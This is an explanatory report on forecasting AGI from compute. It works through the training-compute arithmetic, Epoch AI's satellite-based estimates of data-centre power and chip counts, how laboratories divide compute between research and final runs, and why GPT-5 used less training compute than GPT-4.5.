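# Forecasting AGI from Compute Clusters and Algorithmic Progress, and How Insiders' Judgement Compares with Formal Models

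## What a compute-based forecast of AGI needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all cognitive work at least as well as human professionals. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and also about how to work out a date. One family of methods starts from computing power, or compute: how much of it AI developers have, how fast they add to it and learn to use it better, and how much AGI would take. The idea goes back at least to 1988, when the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain's operations per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. The AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes quantitative forecasts of AI, gives this history in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and rates the method's track record as surprisingly good, although Moravec later moved his date to 2040.

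Forecasters are drawn to compute because they can count it and because it has grown steadily enough to extrapolate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade.

A compute-based forecast of AGI needs three numbers: the compute that a leading developer can put into training a single model today, the yearly factor by which that compute and the methods that use it together improve, and the compute target, which is the amount the forecaster assumes is enough for AGI. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes nearly the same structure in an earlier forecast known as Bio Anchors, and calls the target its most subjective part. Outsiders can measure traces of developers' hardware and spending, but nobody has yet measured how much compute AGI takes.

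### Units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Forecasters measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP used to train the model. They write these totals as powers of ten, where 10²⁷ is a 1 followed by 27 zeros. They compare runs in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is three orders of magnitude larger than a run of 10²⁴.

Newcomers often confuse a cluster's speed, in FLOP per second, with the total number of operations it performs. Cluster size is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the speed of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, puts that speed at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in its *Methodology* for data centres, which is the chip's theoretical peak with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, one chip would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations in a day, and a cluster of 100,000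 would take a hundred days to reach 1.7 × 10²⁷. Real training runs would take longer because they fall short of the peak.

The calculation below should include only the compute that goes into a single training run, because a developer does not use all its chips for one model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a company owns from the compute it uses, which covers research and inference (running finished models for customers) as well as training.

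Training compute alone understates progress, because researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less of it. Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms since a stated base year. If algorithms have become twice as efficient since then, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁶. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses such a multiplier to convert training compute into effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* combines better hardware, larger investment and more efficient algorithms into one growth rate of effective compute, which it conservatively puts at about tenfold a year. With training compute growing fourfold a year, that leaves a factor of about 2.5 for algorithms. A single multiplier is a simplification, and *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might automate the economy, acknowledges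 that it neglects many important features of algorithmic progress.

### The calculation

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the date follows from one line of arithmetic:

years to AGI = log₁₀(compute target ÷ present effective compute) ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)

The fraction is the number of orders of magnitude still to cover divided by the number that developers cover each year.

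Suppose the largest training run today uses 10²⁷ FLOP, a forecaster believes that AGI would take 10³² FLOP with today's algorithms, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The gap is five orders of magnitude and shrinks by one each year, so the forecaster would expect AGI in five years.

Present compute is the measured input, but within any plausible margin of error it affects the forecast date less than the forecaster's assumptions about the target and future growth. With the other inputs held fixed, doubling the estimate of today's largest run to 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP moves the date by less than four months. If growth is fivefold a year instead of tenfold, the wait lengthens from five years to just over seven. With no algorithmic progress, and only the fourfold annual growth in training compute, the wait is 8.3 years. A target a hundred times higher adds two years to the original five.

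Forecasters have disagreed about the target by much more than a factor of a hundred. Davidson's median was 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who now works at the AI Futures Project, had been using 3 × 10²⁹. These figures differ by six and a half orders of magnitude, or six and a half years at tenfold growth a year.

The target is stated "with the algorithms of 2020" because the target and the present effective compute must share a base year. A common mistake is to compare Davidson's 10³⁶ with the raw size of a 2026 training run, which leaves out six years of algorithmic gains. At 2.5-fold a year, those gains multiply effective compute by about 240, or 2.4 orders of magnitude, and omitting them makes the forecast more than two years too late.

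The formula is a first approximation because it assumes steady growth. Growth could slow if chips, money or electricity run short, or quicken if AI begins to speed up AI research. Davidson's own model drops this assumption and lets progress in hardware and algorithms respond to research spending. Single numbers also don't show how unsure the forecaster is, so Davidson and the AI Futures Project both run their models many times with inputs drawn from ranges (Monte Carlo simulation) and look at the resulting spread of dates.

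### Scaling laws

The main evidence that more compute should bring AGI nearer is a set of regularities called scaling laws. Researchers train language models of different sizes and fit an equation that relates each model's prediction error, or loss, to its number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute used. The loss falls smoothly as these grow, so a developer can estimate the loss of a much larger model before training it. *GATE* lists the early and influential scaling laws published by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 among the findings that strengthened the case for forecasting AI from compute.

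Scaling laws alone do not give a date for AGI, because they don't specify the loss at which a model could do an accountant's job or run a research project, so a forecaster has to add that link. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* explicitly assumes that the length of task a model can complete is a function of effective training compute. The link may also differ between kinds of work. Davidson noted that successive GPT models looked set to solve some language benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less training compute than others, and he expected tasks across the whole economy to vary more than that. Forecasters therefore need another basis for estimating the compute required, usually a comparison with the human brain or a trend in measured ability. It is also possible that no amount of compute would be enough with current methods, and Bio Anchors assigned some probability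 to that case.

### Fixing the event

A compute target has to be for a specific event, but forecasters often mean different things by "AGI". The table lists four events that readers easily confuse.

| Event | What the AI must be able to do | A date given for it |
|---|---|---|
| AGI as cognitive work (Davidson) | Readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional | 2040, from Davidson's model with his original settings |
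| High-level machine intelligence | Accomplish every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047, from a 2023 survey of AI researchers |
| Full automation of labour | Carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116, from the same survey |
| Automated coder | Be so useful that an AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming | Mid-2028 and mid-2030, from two forecasters at the AI Futures Project |

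These definitions depend on the exact meaning of a few words. Davidson uses "readily" to mean that using AI for the task would be possible and profitable with less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. His AGI may also be many systems working together. "Every task" includes physical work such as wiring a house, which cognitive definitions leave out, and "more cheaply" adds a condition on running costs that a training target does not cover.

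The automated coder is a much narrower event than the rest. Its dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and are not dates for AGI. For AGI the group uses a separate milestone, AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is stricter than Davidson's standard of a human professional.

The dates in the table come from different people using different methods, so definitions cannot explain all of the spread. The survey shows the effect of definitions more clearly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some answered a question about high-level machine intelligence and others answered one about full automation of labour (*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*). The pooled answers gave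 a 50% chance of the former by 2047 and of the latter by 2116.

The 69-year gap between the two dates is hard to justify, because if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is difficult to see which occupation would be left. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular occupations may make full automation seem more remote. Neither date should be cited as what AI researchers expect without the wording of the question that produced it.

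Both questions told respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption," so a requirement for economic deployment does not explain the 2116 estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers then revised, wrongly states that the estimate requires deployment as well as capability.

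In a compute-based forecast, the choice of event determines how much effective compute is needed. Davidson's best guess was that AGI requires 10,000 times more effective compute than AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, forecasting AGI instead of the 20% threshold adds four years, even with the same assumptions about chips and algorithms.

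### When a capability exists and when people use it

The formula estimates when a training run will first be large enough to produce AGI. Wide use comes later and depends on much more than training. A developer may have enough compute to train a system but too little to run the millions of copies that would take over the world's cognitive work. Davidson distinguishes AGI, which can do any cognitive task, from "100%-AI", which also requires enough computing capacity to do all of them at once.

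Davidson expected capabilities to arrive quickly, with perhaps three years between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. He guessed that actual use would take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, provided that the AI behaves as its developers intend. He expected use to lag because new technologies usually take decades to show up in economic growth, workers and organisations whose jobs are at stake will resist, and people will hesitate to hand over important decisions. He held this view weakly, because a laboratory might keep its systems for its own research and then release far more capable ones all at once, and those might find ways around these obstacles.

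This distinction resolves some apparent disagreements. As Sarma and colleagues observe, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. A compute-based forecast predicts the same kind of date as the computer scientist's, so anyone planning for effects on employment has to estimate separately the delay between AGI and those effects.

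### Other sources of a date

Forecasters also use methods other than compute trends, though some of these overlap with compute-based forecasting. Some forecasters estimate from brain size how much computation the human brain performs, or how much it would take to train something like it, and often use the result as the compute target. Others use economic models, which treat AI research as an industry where money, labour and chips produce better technology, to calculate how fast automation could spread and feed back into further research. Insiders, people who work or recently worked at a leading AI laboratory and have seen unpublished results, often just name a date. According to the AI Futures Project, the most extreme of these dates, from Anthropic and OpenAI, are around 2027 and 2028.

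## Estimating cluster size from outside

AI developers disclose little about their clusters, so forecasters usually have to rely on outside estimates of present compute. The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI's database of AI data centres, which covered 99 sites at the end of November 2026. Epoch AI can make them because a large data centre needs land, electricity and cooling on a scale visible from space.

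### From a satellite image to a chip count

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, and then looks for their exact locations on satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched a known Amazon site in Indiana. To tell an AI data centre from a warehouse, they look for cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

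Free low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. On sharper images, with pixels of 30 cm or less, the researchers can count the cooling units and the fans on each. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment is a guide to the amount of power. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

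IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others. A "1 GW data centre" may therefore have only 710 to 830 MW for computers.

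The researchers check the result against permits and company statements. Air-quality permits, for instance, give the number and size of a site's diesel backup generators. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak load, but increasingly falls short of it at the largest sites. Epoch compared six estimates of total power per building at Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

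Sometimes the owner discloses its chip count, which gives a more reliable figure. SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), owns the Colossus 2 site in Memphis. SpaceX said in a stock-market filing that the first cluster there has about 110,000 Nvidia chips and draws 210 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) treats the 210 MW as server power and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power. The 121 chillers visible on the site in September 2025 could have supported about 200 MW, so the two methods roughly agree.

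More often the chips are unknown, and Epoch AI estimates their number from the site's power. It assumes that the site holds the kinds of chip its owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened, and divides the IT power by the power each chip and its share of the other equipment would use. At Abilene, for example, two buildings with a combined 206 MW hold an estimated 100,800 Nvidia B300 chips, which works out to about 2 kW per chip. Each B300 counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, so the two buildings provide about 255,000 H100-equivalents.

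Epoch estimates a site's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. It uses the same rate for every site and every type of chip, so the cost estimates in its database are not independent evidence for its power estimates.

Epoch expects its figure for a site's IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Where Epoch had another estimate for comparison, its cooling model gave 77% to 118% of that value, but Epoch had tuned the model partly on the same comparisons, so the agreement overstates the model's accuracy. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which it rejected as unrealistic for a building of that size.

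### Google Omaha, building by building

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the Nebraska site at 199,000 H100-equivalents, 237 MW of IT power and $9.0 billion as of September 2026. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents, 395 MW and $15.0 billion for the third quarter of 2028, so compute would grow 4.5-fold while power grew 1.7-fold.

| Building | Operational | IT power added | H100-equivalents added | H100-equivalents per MW |
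|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 500 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 600 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,400 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 | 3,800 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 | 5,100 |

Compute grows faster than power because newer chips perform more operations per watt. Each building adds 79 MW, but Epoch assumes that Google will fill it with the chips available when it opens, so the fifth building provides ten times as much compute as the first.

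The evidence is weaker further down the table. An image from 15 May 2026 showed Building 3 almost complete, and Epoch assumed that it opened at the end of June. Google had not begun Buildings 4 and 5. Epoch expects them because there is enough cleared land, and it estimates Building 4's date from how long Building 3 took. Its assumption about chips matters even more. In June 2026 Epoch projected about 320,000 H100-equivalents at Omaha for July 2027. By September it had moved the completion date back a year and nearly tripled the projected compute. The new figure also looks high compared with Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin site, which is due for completion a few months earlier. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) projects additions there that work out at about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, less than half the rate for Omaha's last building.

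### The largest sites and their growth

These were the five largest sites in Epoch AI's ranking on 30 November 2026:

| Site | Owner of the chips | User | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
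| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

The leading site depends on the date and the measure. Three days earlier, Epoch AI had ranked New Carlisle first by IT power, at 1,037 MW against 946 MW for Colossus 2, while Colossus 2 led on compute with 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. A site can't install 300 MW in three days, so the change in first place came from an update to the database. New Carlisle ranks lower on compute than on power because its Amazon Trainium2 chips deliver less compute per watt than the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Fairwater Wisconsin first by planned size, with 2,263 MW of IT power projected for 2028.

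In June 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the compute of the largest single site had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The estimate is based on only ten record-setting observations. To see how much errors in them mattered, Epoch randomly varied the sizes and dates and refitted the trend 1,000 times, and 90% of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. A hundredfold increase would take 3.9 years at the central rate, 5.5 years at the low end and 2.8 years at the high end.

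The record for IT power doubled more slowly, every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is about 2.3-fold a year, so compute per watt at the largest site improved about 1.4-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which appeared before most of the sites in the table opened, found somewhat slower growth. The performance of leading clusters had doubled every nine months, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Their power had doubled every year.

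Revised estimates for individual sites can also change the record for cluster size. In June, Epoch estimated that Prometheus had reached a record of about 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, but by October it had cut its estimate for the site to 536,000. The trend has still held so far. The line fitted in June, extended to 30 November, gives about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, close to the latest figure for Colossus 2.

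Epoch AI did not expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected growth to return to trend around the end of that year, when two large sites in Iowa and Louisiana were due to open. It has since cut the projected compute of the Iowa site, QTS Cedar Rapids, from 3.7 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents (*AI data centers updates*). The growth rate also describes the largest site, not the largest training run.

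### Testing the forecasts of November 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) named five sites that would probably reach 1 GW of total facility power in 2026, and gave a month for each. Epoch's later estimates of IT power are in *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), *Colossus 2*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026), *Meta Prometheus* (2026) and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). The table multiplies these estimates by 1.2 and 1.4, Epoch's two usual values for peak PUE, to give a range for total power.

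| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimates of IT power | Implied total power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 626 MW in December 2025; 910 MW on 23 March 2026 | 0.75–0.88 GW; 1.09–1.27 GW | About two months late |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 490 MW on 6 April; 946 MW on 15 June | 0.59–0.69 GW; 1.14–1.32 GW | Up to four months late |
| Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026, "borderline" | 636 MW in July and November | 0.76–0.89 GW | Not reached |
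| Prometheus | May 2026 | 471 MW on 2 October; 676 MW on 30 November | 0.57–0.66 GW; 0.81–0.95 GW | Not reached by 30 November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 412 MW in July; 618 MW on 10 September; 824 MW on 1 November | 0.49–0.58 GW; 0.74–0.87 GW; 0.99–1.15 GW | Probably about three months late |

None of the five sites was on time. Abilene's delay is uncertain because its last two buildings have not been confirmed. Oracle told investors on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings. At Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW per building, those six total about 880 MW, so the site would need a seventh to pass 1 GW. Epoch AI dated the last two to 1 November by comparing how they looked in March with how an earlier building had looked.

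The forecast for Fayetteville was wrong about size as well as timing. Epoch AI projects no further growth there, and 636 MW of IT power would need a peak PUE of almost 1.6 to reach 1 GW in total. Builders have started two more buildings, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will be the tenant. Prometheus, which Meta is assembling from weatherproof tents, rented space and ordinary data-centre buildings, is the furthest behind. Epoch AI's October entry projects 1,022 MW of IT power there in the third quarter of 2028, although the site's total power should pass 1 GW before then.

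The forecasts deserve some leniency because Epoch AI says each of its 1 GW milestones is the earliest date by which it expects the site to have reached the threshold, so more sites should be late than early. Its claim that several sites would pass 1 GW in 2026 appears correct, and so was its forecast of 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2 that year. However, this test compares Epoch's forecasts with its own estimates, and some of the dates are inferred. For example, Epoch dated the March expansion at New Carlisle from how long earlier buildings there had taken.

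Users of the database should therefore treat projected opening dates as early and allow several months for delay. Completion dates further ahead have slipped more. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but it now projects the second quarter of 2028. These errors are small for an AGI forecast. If compute doubles every seven months, a four-month delay leaves the largest site about a third smaller than expected on a given day and moves a forecast date by about four months at most.

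### Plans, owners and unknown chips

Construction that has not started is much harder to forecast. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Michael Thomas counted 59 US data centres whose developers planned to build about 90 GW of their own generating capacity. About 2 GW was operating in mid-2026, and 60% existed only as announcements or early plans. Thomas runs Cleanview, a company that sells data on such projects. Epoch AI avoids much of this problem by including a planned site only if construction has begun and the site has a significant chance of being completed.

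Plans can also change after building starts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but dropped the idea, and that Microsoft then took an adjacent 900 MW site. A forecaster who had credited the whole expansion to OpenAI would have attributed roughly the right amount of compute to the wrong company.

Permits reveal a project early, but waiting for them can delay it. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for the 2.45 GW power plant of an OpenAI and Oracle site, and Thomas expects the site to miss its planned 2027 opening. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. It had agreed to supply Microsoft with computing capacity in nine stages, seven of which depend on that plant. Thomas estimates that on-site generation at US data centres could reach 13 GW by the end of 2027 if every project with a signed tenant stays on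 schedule, but as little as 5 GW if many are similarly delayed.

AGI forecasters need to know which developer can use a cluster, and ownership is a poor guide. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 1, the older site in Memphis, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) records that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of its capacity. Counting the site by owner would credit SpaceXAI with 276,000 H100-equivalents that it cannot use for its own models. At some other sites, the user is a guess. Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user at Omaha, for example, but marks this as speculative.

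Analysts disagree about how much satellite images can reveal about the chips in a data centre. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number and type of chips and the power they consume are difficult to extract from images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes their objection. Its author, who had worked on Epoch's database, accepts that images cannot show indoor hardware but defends using them to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity. The record on power supports this defence, but Heim and Pilz have a strong case on chip types. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu in China from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because it had changed its view of which chips were inside. Its power estimate barely moved, from 199 to 197 MW.

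The database also misses many sites. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 MW, and others are hard to assess because their cooling equipment is not visible from above. These gaps affect estimates of the world's total compute more than estimates of the largest cluster's size, because the researchers look for the biggest sites first, though they acknowledge that they may have missed a large one outside the United States.

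### Chinese sites

An oversight of that kind would affect a comparison between countries most if it involved China. Epoch AI still covers mostly American sites, and outside the United States it often lacks the permits it uses to learn about future plans. Chinese substations are often indoors, which hides one of the usual signs of a data centre.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the size of Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from limited evidence. To judge whether a building is operating, Epoch looks for coloured streaks that moving fans leave on satellite images, water vapour above the cooling towers, and cars parked outside. To estimate the number of chips, it multiplies each building's reported capacity by the reported occupancy rate for server racks in the area, about 76%. As of November 2026, the estimate is 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, revised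 that month from 89,000.

Epoch AI's report on the site puts its compute at 7% of Colossus 2's. Its IT power was 18% of the 946 MW that Epoch then gave for Colossus 2. Huawei's chips therefore deliver much less compute per watt, and comparing Chinese and American sites by power alone would greatly understate the gap in compute. The 7% figure covers only this campus, not China as a whole. In June 2026, Epoch AI's data included a larger Chinese site, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents.

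## Working out how large a training run a cluster allows

To turn the size of a cluster into training compute, forecasters multiply four numbers:

training compute (FLOP) = chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a cluster achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because parts fail.

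Take a cluster of 1.4 million H100-equivalents, the size Epoch AI forecast for Colossus 2 in 2026 and close to its latest estimate for the site. Suppose that each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that utilisation is 35%, and that training lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

1.4 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of any model's training compute was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI had estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, the model before it. The hypothetical run would use about eight times as much compute as Grok 4's. If the largest run had kept growing fourfold a year from September 2025, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, and Colossus 2 is large enough for a run of that size.

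### Checking the inputs

The peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second is roughly what an H100 reaches with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI defines an H100-equivalent by the 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. A developer that trains with 8-bit numbers could therefore fit up to twice as many operations into the same 100 days. Utilisation has to be a fraction of the same peak speed used in the rest of the calculation, or the result can be wrong by a factor of two.

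A utilisation of 35% may be too high. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the main stage of training. They chose a low range because they assumed the companies they were studying had trained on Nvidia's H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. At 15%, the training run in the example would use 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

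Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. With the formula, speed and utilisation used above, that comes to between 1.1 × 10²⁶ and 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch's mid-2025 table of large models has a lower figure, 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently inferred from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested that method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The hardware estimate is more direct, but its upper end is almost five times its lower end.

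A developer can link several sites, so a training run can be larger than a single site allows. In *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI expects large workloads to spread increasingly across data centres to reduce the power each one needs. In practice, though, a run is more likely to be much smaller than the formula's estimate, because developers need their chips for other work.

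### How laboratories divide their compute

SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with two other companies. Each company uses its part to run finished models for customers, test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic training data, and train models it never releases. The final training run, which produces the released model, comes at the end of this work.

Developers rarely publish the split, so most of the evidence comes from press reports and stock-market filings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI in 2025, and Epoch AI has separately compiled Anthropic figures for the same year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) analyses the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026. Denain and Wu cover OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

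| Developer and period | Research and development (R&D) as a share of compute spending | Final runs as a share of R&D compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Unknown |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66%, including its own use of Claude | Unknown |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | Not estimated | 22.6% |
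| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | Not estimated | 12.3% |

Final runs took less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at all three companies for which an estimate exists. The exact percentages are less certain. The OpenAI figure relies on documents shown to investors before the end of 2024 and on a guess about how the company spread its research costs over time. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only narrow to between $5 million and $51 million.

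These are also shares of spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

The effect on a forecast can be large. OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Suppose it ran that many for a year, gave half to R&D, and used 9.6% of that half for final runs, as in 2024. At the speed and utilisation used above, all its final runs would total about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a quarter of what the smaller cluster in the first example could do in 100 days. OpenAI could still use a very large cluster for a short time. It would need about 305,000 H100-equivalents to fit all that training into 100 days.

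A developer can also enlarge its final training runs without buying more chips by giving them a larger share of its R&D compute. Raising that share from 10% to 40% would give them four times as much compute. Similarly, *AI in 2030* argues that training runs can grow faster than the world's installed AI capacity for some time, because a frontier run uses only about 2.5% of that capacity while it is under way. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company will use about 20% of its compute for training runs, 35% for experiments and 20% for generating data. Those percentages are forecasts, so they are not evidence of what laboratories do now.

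### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but Epoch considers this ranking very likely.

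Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pre-training), then train it further for particular kinds of work (post-training). Until 2024, most models used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, new post-training methods taught models to reason at length before answering. Epoch estimates very roughly that, with these methods, a model could match earlier performance using a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on the new post-training gives the same performance as spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on the older post-training.

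OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the post-training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, while competitors, especially Anthropic, were ahead in programming. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled during 2025, and its projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion. A forecaster who assumed that more chips meant a larger training run would have predicted an increase for GPT-5, when training compute actually fell.

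Some published forecasts make this assumption. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which appeared about two months before GPT-5, projects the size of the largest future run from the cost of its cluster, the computing speed a dollar buys, and the length of training. GPT-5 shows that the largest run need not produce the best model, though it does not refute the projection, since another company may still train a larger model. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, so their compute grew less than 1.6-fold a year. Over the same period, compute in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year.

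A forecast that switches to the slower growth rate must also account for the compute saved by better post-training, normally as algorithmic progress, or its date will be too late. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models. Capabilities improved faster while the training compute of most leading models grew slowly.

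Epoch expected the shift to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach the same level as pre-training in eight months. Further growth would then cost about as much as enlarging the whole run. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

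### What training compute now measures

The new post-training relies on reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ways of reasoning more likely. Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which uses chips at a much lower utilisation than pre-training does. Denain and Wu put this utilisation at 5% to 20% in the body of their article and at 1% to 10% in the appendix. Across both ranges, if the 1.4-million-chip cluster did nothing but reinforcement learning for 100 days, it would perform between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with 4.2 × 10²⁷ for pre-training. Both runs would use the same hardware for the same time, so runs that cost the same can have very different FLOP totals.

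The start and end of a run are also harder to define. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. There is no agreed answer. A forecaster comparing published estimates should at least check that they all include post-training.

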